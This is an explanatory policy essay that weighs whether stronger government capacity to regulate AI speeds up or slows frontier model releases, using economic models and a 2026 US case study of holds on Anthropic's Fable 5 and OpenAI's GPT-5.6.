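# Does stronger state capacity to regulate AI speed up or slow frontier deployment?

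## What state capacity and frontier deployment mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build these models, and governments have begun to set up public bodies to examine them. Some of these bodies only test models and report what they find, while others can demand documents, attach conditions to a release or stop it. When such a body gains staff, money and expertise, new models might reach the public later because officials find more to check and object to. Models might also reach the public sooner, because officials who understand a model can decide quickly and because the public, the courts and politicians accept their decisions more easily.

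This dispute is partly about what "regulation" means. Someone who complains that regulation slows AI may be referring to officials' legal power over a release, demanding requirements for developers, or simply any state involvement.

### Capacity, authority and strictness

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines it more precisely as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. If two governments adopt the same rule for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to get the result. Lindvall and Teorell identify revenue, a competent workforce and information as the main resources behind that strength. They use an example from the sociologist Michael Mann, in which the Red Queen in *Alice in Wonderland* can order someone's head cut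 off but would need capacity to hunt Alice down.

Capacity in this sense helps a government whether it wants models released quickly or held back. Lindvall and Teorell also warn against circular reasoning in their field, where scholars infer from a good outcome that the state must be capable, then use that capacity to explain the outcome. Similarly, calling a regulator capable because it approves products fast makes it true by definition that capacity speeds up deployment. Staff, budgets, access to models and working procedures are better evidence of capacity, since one can assess them without knowing how fast the regulator is.

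A government that wants to judge frontier AI models needs people who can write tests for dangerous abilities, staff and computing power to run the tests on each new model, and enough contact with industry and the intelligence agencies to know what is coming. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that the US testing centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, but its budget was about $15 million. Access to models was a separate problem, as the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still could not use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, weeks after its release to selected partners.

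Regulatory authority is the legal power to require, permit, delay or forbid something, and expertise does not confer it. When the White House issued an executive order on frontier models in June 2026, Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that a compulsory permit system would have needed authorization from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. It can also be unclear whether an existing law grants the power officials claim. The same month, officials used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether that law covered the case.

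Strictness is how much the rules demand before a product may be released. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, treats it as separate from capacity and shows how the two interact. She writes about the government's own software, so the lesson applies to regulating companies only by analogy. FISMA, a US security law, lists about 300 controls and lets government teams pick the relevant ones. Managers who lack the expertise to tell which are relevant insist on all of them, which makes the law stricter in practice and adds months, sometimes years.

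Each of the three can exist without the others:

- Capacity without authority: the US testing centre has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and, as the James Madison Institute notes, it does so on a voluntary basis.
- Authority without capacity: California's SB 53 obliges large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of certain risks, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find no mechanism for checking whether the summaries are accurate.
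- Strictness without either: a bill in the US Congress would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It had no legal force when Kwon and Casper wrote, and they point out that officials would already have to know which companies to ask.

Authority without capacity can also leave developers unsure what the government expects. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. The June executive order leaned toward capacity without authority. It ruled out mandatory licensing, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlighted its plan for a government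 benchmark that could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A later licensing law would need such a benchmark.

Licensing means that nobody may release a product until a public body approves it. It is "de facto" when no law requires approval but developers wait for it anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this charge against a testing framework that the administration reportedly finalised in August 2026 and declined to publish. Legitimacy is acceptance by the public, courts and politicians that officials made a decision properly and that it should stand. Lindvall and Teorell (2017) want legitimacy kept out of the definition of capacity, because merging the two makes it impossible to study how they affect each other. The speed-up view depends on one such effect, that a capable regulator earns acceptance,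 and this could turn out to be false.

AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, test models and research their risks, but usually can't block a release. Licensing agencies, such as those for medicines and nuclear reactors, must approve a product before anyone may sell or run it. Regulatory sandboxes let a firm try out a product under supervision for a limited time, while the regulator relaxes or explains some of the rules.

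### From training to everyday use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a model. They collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then alternate between testing the model and refining it with narrower data and feedback, called post-training, until it meets their specification. Finally, they combine the model with filters, tools and an interface.

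Deployment means making a model available for use, and it usually begins well before public release. Kwon and Casper call it internal deployment when only the organisation that built the model can use it. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and they may let the model run code on company servers or start training runs.

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, the company held a 24-hour review before it opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for dangerous abilities. On 7 April Anthropic released it as a limited preview, available only to a small number of partners that maintain important software and only for defensive security work. The general public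 got its first model of this class, Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 was one of two forms of a newer system and had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered the other form, Mythos 5, to trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Wide internal use of Mythos Preview therefore began 42 days before its release to partners and 105 days before the public release of Fable 5.

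A regulator can touch all of these steps, with different tools and very uneven force.

| Step | What happens | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model from data and computing power | Restrict access to chips or data; require developers to register |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model, often with fewer safeguards | Require reports, with little means of checking them |
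| Pre-deployment testing | The developer and outsiders look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Run its own tests, by agreement or under a law |
| Limited preview | Selected customers get access | Apply release rules, where the law counts any outside user; press for a shorter or longer customer list |
| General release | Anyone can use the model | Require disclosures or approval; forbid or reverse the release |
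| Uptake | People and organisations put the model to work | Act indirectly, through sector rules, public purchasing and public trust |

Most regulatory powers apply at external release, because that is when outsiders can see the model. Kwon and Casper report that California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, a limited preview would seem to count as deployment, but internal use would not. Separate clauses cover "extensive" internal use, but neither statute defines "extensive". Kwon and Casper read European Union law as covering most internal use too, though through a less direct and untested legal argument. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, also found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release.

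These definitions affect what counts as slower deployment. If a regulator delays only a model's general release, the company can still use the model in the meantime, including for research on the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies may increasingly choose to limit external deployment to gain a competitive advantage. The public would then see fewer releases while companies used their most capable systems internally.

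### Three measures of speed

"Speed up" and "slow" can refer to the time between a product being ready and its release, to the number and kind of products released, or to their uptake. A single rule can speed up deployment by one of these measures and slow it by another.

Short delays matter more in this industry than in most. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Ball's explanation that companies recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day hold on only one company uses up a quarter of it. A hold on all rivals costs each of them less, because none of them overtakes the others during the wait.

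Readiness is hard to date, however. Developers seldom announce it, and a model may be commercially ready before it is safe to release. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview from general release, so it would be wrong to count the whole 105 days as regulatory delay. Review time, the interval from a product's submission to the regulator's decision, is easier to find but leaves out the months a company may spend preparing its submission. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* instead compares European and American release dates for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The recorded delay is therefore zero if a developer postpones a launch worldwide to satisfy European rules, or if the US government holds a model back everywhere.

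GovAI also counts the models that never arrived, and its data show that the kind of product matters as well as the number. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model, but programmers there could build on it the same day as Americans, so whether it was late in Europe depends on the product. Fable 5 is similarly hard to classify because the public received it on 9 June without some of its abilities.

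Uptake is how widely people and organisations use released models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, suggests that the economic benefits of AI depend mainly on wide adoption and much less on low barriers to advanced development. If this is right, a review that delayed a model by a month but persuaded hospitals and banks to use it could still increase those benefits overall. It is hard to measure whether reviews persuade anyone, because price, language and infrastructure also affect adoption.

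### The problem of comparison

A regulator that takes 30 days to review a model can delay deployment less than a government with no standing procedure, which imposes no routine wait but may still step in when a model alarms it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described how a US administration that opposed AI regulation came to steer the industry through company-by-company interventions with few published standards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action against Anthropic arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the action, with no formal test or agreed threshold, when customers were already using the product.

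A little arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Suppose a review adds *r* days to every release. Without the review, a model has a probability *p* of running into a sudden halt that lasts *L* days on average, and with it the probability falls to *q*. The review shortens the average wait only if

*r* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If a review takes 30 days and a halt lasts 120, the review has to cut the chance of a halt by more than 25 percentage points to save time on average. Bans, lawsuits and public refusal can be counted the same way, often with a much larger *L*. Nobody has good figures for *p* and *q* in frontier AI, so people who assume very different values can each be reasoning correctly. The value of *r* can also vary, because a company that knows a review is coming can run it alongside its own tests and lose few days or none.

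Creating a regulator also differs from strengthening an existing one. Comparing a country that has a regulator with one that doesn't tests authority and strictness at least as much as capacity. Isolating capacity requires a case where powers and rules stay roughly the same while staff or expertise changes. Even then the timing can mislead, because governments tend to hire after a scare or a backlog, when decisions are already slow.

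### Who needs the answer

Developers and their investors have the most direct interest. Ball's point about the training bill also applies to data centres, which companies build on the assumption of a worldwide market. Selling access to a hundred approved firms would not cover their cost. Foreign customers also have a stake, and GovAI suggests that US national security action may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

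The answer affects what people who want AI to be safe should ask for. Many of them support public testing bodies in the hope of catching dangerous models or gaining time. If state capacity speeds up deployment, these bodies could improve the checks but also lead to earlier release of the systems that worry their supporters. If it slows deployment, companies that now cooperate with testing have a reason to stop.

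Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think optimists and pessimists can agree to build capacity now and postpone strict rules. They expect this to cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their list of measures, though, includes mandatory government testing before release, which is an exercise of authority and could delay deployment by days. The James Madison Institute accepts voluntary testing but expects future administrations to use any regulatory choke point they inherit as a political tool. The agreement Winter and Bullock hope for depends on whether a government that has learned to evaluate models can refrain from claiming the power to block them.

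## How a regulator could slow or speed deployment

Some critics expect state capacity to slow releases because they fear that a government able to evaluate models will go on to block them. They also point to paperwork, compliance costs and public careers that reward caution. Others expect greater capacity to speed up releases because they think a capable regulator clears its queue faster, panics less and makes customers more willing to buy. One agency could produce all of these effects at once, so the net result depends on their relative sizes.

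### Why a regulator might slow releases

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, favours "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without asking permission first. As Winter and Bullock summarise this position, government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards, but do little more. Londoño (2026) argues against pre-approval in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In Londoño's view, an agency that decides when a model is safe enough would fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, punish firms the government dislikes and leave the law uncertain. Industry influence might, however, get established companies quick approvals while newcomers waited.

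Winter and Bullock accept that governments overregulated nuclear power. But they argue that supporters of permissionless innovation tacitly assume AI will stay fairly ordinary, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. They expect some regulation if AI becomes militarily important, whatever libertarians prefer.

Extra steps are the simplest source of delay. Pahlka calls government software approval a "vetocracy", in which every official in a chain must agree to a launch. For example, if six officials each independently approve 95% of launches, about 26% of launches will be blocked. She also notes that lawyers and compliance officers far outnumber the people who understand the technology. Hiring more technical staff might therefore shorten a review, while hiring more people with a veto would lengthen it.

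Compliance also costs money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites a finding that the EU's AI Act places large burdens on companies, and an estimate that regulatory restrictions of all kinds cut economic growth by around 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. Both mostly reflect how much the rules demand, so they are weak evidence about the effect of state capacity. A better-staffed regulator could reduce the cost of complying with a given rule. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, recommends broad principles backed by guidance and dialogue with firms. Regulators need skilled staff to provide that guidance and dialogue.

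More staff may do less to reduce delays caused by fear of blame. The public can see the harm from a product that officials approved, but rarely sees what it lost because they waited. Malladi's *Judged in Hindsight* models a regulator whose critics will know how everything turned out. The regulator tries to minimise her worst possible regret, so she limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. The model also explains why regulators may hesitate despite strong favourable evidence.

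An agency with spare staff may also regulate more products. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as a benefit, because regulators would need the extra capacity if many more companies reached the frontier. But every newly covered model would face a review that was not required before.

The last objection is that regulators with the means to act drastically may do so too early or unwisely, which Winter and Bullock call "giving the government a hammer". Winter and Bullock can't rule this out, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also argue that hiring experts and running tests don't give regulators the power to halt anything. This reply is weaker if the power already exists elsewhere in government. Londoño points out that an administration needs only one usable legal tool, such as export controls, and a testing office's findings could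 give it a reason to use that tool.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed. It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called regulation "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Companies' predictions about which rules would slow them down are therefore weak evidence.

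### Why a regulator might speed releases

If developers must wait for a decision, more reviewers should shorten the wait, as happened at the US drug regulator after it hired more staff in the 1990s. Expertise could help too. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who depends on companies for information about their products. As more firms compete and the expected benefit grows, she becomes harder to persuade and approves less often. A regulator who could run her own tests would presumably depend less on the firms, though the paper's result is about how often she approves products, not how long she takes.

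Clear procedures could also make investment easier. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of liability law. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the improvised US process of 2026 is worse in some respects. An established agency has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge those reasons.

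Buyers may also value the review. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator who bases approval on experiments that nobody can rig. The experiments reduce uncertainty about the products on sale, and the approval rule keeps out some of the worst. In the model, the reduction in uncertainty alone is enough to increase consumption, even among consumers who don't mind risk. Public acceptance could work similarly in politics, since a release that voters and courts regard as properly approved is less likely to face a ban or a lawsuit.

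Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government may impose "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation" once it realises how much AI is about to change. A better-informed government could respond to an emergency with narrower measures. This is plausible, but they argue it from general principles and don't compare how often capable and incapable governments overreact.

### Capacity as a wider choice

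Winter and Bullock argue mainly that capacity lets a government choose well later, whichever way the evidence points. They expect recruitment, secure testing and well-designed legal powers to take years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have few good options left. For example, SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. Changing the threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency with the authority and staff to follow the technology could have updated it much sooner, either tightening or loosening the rules.

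Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments may struggle to build such capacity because agencies are slow to adopt new technology, which AI oversight will probably require, and because public debt makes ambitious programmes hard to fund. Ball therefore wants private bodies to do much of the oversight. Winter and Bullock answer that a competent public office would still have to license and supervise those bodies.

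These mechanisms would leave different traces in the record:

| Mechanism | Expected effect | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Added steps | Slower | Review time rises with the number of offices that must sign, even when testing takes no longer |
| Compliance cost | Slower | Small developers avoid the market; companies spend longer preparing submissions |
| Blame for harm | Slower | Decisions wait after testing has finished; approvals slow down after a scandal |
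| Growth of scope | Slower | The agency covers more models after its budget rises, and the queue stays long |
| Ready instrument | Slower | Officials halt more models as expertise grows, over dangers they used to tolerate |
| Shorter queues | Faster | Review time falls after hiring, with the rules unchanged |
| Less uncertainty | Faster | Review times vary less; investment and advance orders rise once criteria are public |
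| Public acceptance | Faster | Uptake rises on approval, especially where people trust the regulator |
| Fewer panicked interventions | Faster | Emergency halts are rarer and shorter where officials already know the model |
| Wider choice | Either | Equally capable governments move at different speeds and change course quickly on new evidence |

Several of these could appear together, so researchers need cases that separate them. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses differences between American and European testing requirements for medical devices to study the information testing produces and the costs it imposes.

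### An illustrative queue

A simple model shows how much staffing can matter. Suppose an office has one reviewer, submissions arrive at random, and the length of each review also varies at random. The average time from submission to decision, in years, is then

W = 1/(*m* − *a*),

where *a* is the number of submissions a year and *m* is the number of reviews the office can complete a year. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe a real agency.

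| Arrangement | *a* | *m* | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small office | 10 | 12 | 6 months |
| Larger office | 10 | 24 | about 26 days |
| Larger office with wider scope | 20 | 24 | 3 months |
| No standing review, 29% chance of a 90-day emergency halt | n/a | n/a | about 26 days |

In the small office, a review takes one month on average, so a submission spends the other five months in the queue. Doubling the office's capacity cuts the total delay to a seventh of its previous length, because spare capacity grows from two reviews a year to fourteen.

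Much of that gain is lost if the regulator has to review more models. With 20 submissions a year, the average wait is three months instead of the small office's six, but twice as many models wait, so the total delay is still 60 months a year. With 22 submissions, the average wait would return to six months.

The larger office and the emergency halts produce the same average delay but very different risks of a long one. About 3% of submissions to the larger office would take longer than 90 days. With no standing review, 29% of models would be halted for 90 days and the other 71% would face no delay. A company with a fixed launch date might prefer the office, while one that expected not to be halted would prefer no standing review. If the chance of a halt were only 10%, the expected delay without standing review would fall to nine days, and the office would be slower on average.

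The model leaves out the time a developer saves by running its own tests alongside the official review. It also doesn't account for rivals often releasing models close together, which would lengthen the queue. A larger office might run more tests on each model instead of reviewing more models, so *m* could rise by less than the staff does. The formula gives a long-run average, which an office with ten submissions a year might take years to approach. The comparison also assumes that review prevents every emergency halt, and it leaves out refusals and any harm that review prevents.

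### Models of learning about harm

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Their answers depend heavily on how people find out about the danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, its damage grows with its abilities, and some sectors that adopt it can't switch back. Society learns only by waiting. If μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, each period without a disaster lowers it according to

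dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. The number of sectors using the technology makes no difference to this learning. Starting from a 20% chance of disaster and a λ of 0.05 a year, the estimate is still about 8% after twenty quiet years.

Gradual adoption is therefore best. In the paper's numerical example, the old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth justifies more caution because it increases the possible damage, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit is far in the future. This result holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth leads to more adoption. The example covers adoption across an economy over decades, so it can't show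 how many days a regulator should delay a single model.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would have to know how harmful the technology is in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. A regulator whose only tool is delay therefore has reason to use it, but one that can make the technology safer may have reason to speed up adoption.

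Gans changes the assumption about learning. In this two-period model, harm shows up only when people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show up. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the larger damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If a harmful technology can be withdrawn, full early adoption is worthwhile when

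*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of trying it, and the last is the later benefit if it proves safe. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who learns nothing from use should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Learning from use raises that limit to about 39%.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial on balance becomes more cautious, while a pessimistic one may allow some use to learn about its harm. Nobody needs to adopt early for this purpose if laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead.

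Gans's equations also imply that better testing can justify a longer wait. With the same numbers, a 20% chance of harm and adoption that can't be undone, immediate adoption is better if the laboratory would detect a real harm less than about 37% of the time during the first period. Waiting is better if the detection rate is higher. Improving a weak testing body could therefore slow the first release while making the later decision safer.

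*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. In their model, the regulator may know less than the company, which cares too little about harm or gains too much from success. A cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports a similar cap that can serve as the boundary of a regulatory sandbox. Both policies need officials who can measure use, enforce the limit and understand new evidence, but better evidence could raise or lower the cap.

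Whether these models favour speed therefore depends on two assumptions, that use reveals harms tests would miss and that a release can be reversed. Frontier AI only partly fits each one. Tests can find direct dangers such as hacking skill, but Gans argues that effects on students or social media may appear only after people change their behaviour. A company can withdraw an online model, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

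### Models of trust and adoption

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked for others, to study the claim that regulation increases acceptance of AI. In the model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing extra, so they always do better by not enforcing the rules.

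This changes when users can see a regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if that reputation is good. Regulators receive funding only when people adopt, so they have a reason to enforce. Once users trust the system and developers comply, regulators gain from enforcing if their funding exceeds the cost. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, the simulations can reach full trust, effective regulation and safe development. At a cost of 5, regulators no longer gain from enforcing, and conditional trust can reduce adoption below the level it would reach without that condition. Alalawi and colleagues recommend investing in government capacity to assess large AI systems for this reason. Their funding assumption matters, however, because many public agencies have budgets that don't depend on how many people use the product.

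*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers and act as watchdogs over regulators. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let users deal with developers repeatedly and define trust as checking less often. They treat regulation as a fixed penalty for unsafe products. In their model, AI becomes safe and widely used when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is not too burdensome for users to do at least occasionally. In one simulation with a low penalty and burdensome checks, users adopted the technology without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

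Whether regulation raises or lowers adoption depends on whether unsafe AI leaves its users worse off than no AI. If it does, users stay away until a regulator makes the product trustworthy, so effective regulation raises adoption. If even an unsafe product is useful, people adopt it anyway, and costly regulation can only reduce adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch without a regulator's approval, which suggests that many consumers are in the second group. A hospital or bank that would be liable for a model's mistakes may be closer to the first. None of these game models uses data on real users, and Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real-world evidence.

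## The United States in 2026: two model releases held back

In June 2026 the US government held back two frontier model releases within two weeks. It used export-control law against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. It then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which reached the general public 13 days later than OpenAI had planned. The government had no standing procedure for judging such models until officials finished one in August, so that year's releases before and after the change can be roughly compared.

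### The April alarm and the June executive order

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its hacking ability caught the federal government largely unprepared. The Institute for Progress describes a hurried response in which the White House set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Within a month officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

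Officials disagreed about how restrictive the new policy should be, which delayed it for weeks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

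*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

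In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe the arrangement as a review of up to 30 days before release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over 30 days before general release. The order also sets no deadline for the government to finish a review and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

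Section 3(c) rules out using the framework provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, after the US government and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

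Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because an order about foreigners applied immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time. A few days' notice might have let it keep serving some American customers.

The order followed Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, that the government's letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had already found that other publicly available models could do what the report described. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check it.

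Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that if recalling a model over a narrow bypass became the general standard, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The models came back in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some customers waited longer because Anthropic still had to restore Fable 5 on other companies' cloud platforms and was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

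Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company changed. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 therefore came back slightly less useful, a cost that a count of days leaves out. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators;
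- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- set aside computing power and staff for joint research;
- work with other companies on a shared security standard.

It isn't clear which of these the government demanded and which Anthropic offered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which doesn't settle the question.

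### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to another account in the article, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

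The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. The company accepted the limit while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

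On 8 July the administration lifted the restrictions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and general release followed on 9 July. Altman had publicly said that OpenAI planned an open launch for 26 June, so 13 days is a reasonable estimate of the delay. OpenAI made some use of the time, as Fortune (2026) reported that human testers would spend two more weeks looking for weaknesses before the wider launch.

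| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export-control order, three days after release | The same order | Request before release |
| Start | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
| Access during the hold | No customers | No customers until 26 June, then more than 100 US organisations | About 20 companies at first |
| End | 1 July | 26 June for the first customers | 9 July |
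| Delay | 19 days | 14 days for the first customers | 13 days |

If the profitable period after a release lasts four months, the 19-day interruption took up about 16% of it. It probably did more harm than an equally long delay before launch would have, because customers had already begun to use Fable 5 and couldn't know on 12 June how long it would be unavailable.

### The testing centre and its part in the decisions

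The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main office for testing frontier models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick narrowed its focus to national security and foreign AI. No law requires companies to act on its findings.

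CAISI's budget of about $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The Institute for Progress' $84 million estimate for the centre includes nearly $25 million to develop tests and standards and about $14 million to run tests and monitor the field. Even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million. The estimate allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for roughly 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The UK's institute has almost six times CAISI's budget.

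The White House and members of Congress had proposed more money for CAISI. The White House's request, prepared before Mythos appeared, was for $27 million for 2027. In late June a House committee took up a bill that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice.

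CAISI had problems besides funding in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the pause was to last while the administration put the executive order into effect. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the NSA the decision about which models to cover and lists NIST's director among the officials to consult.

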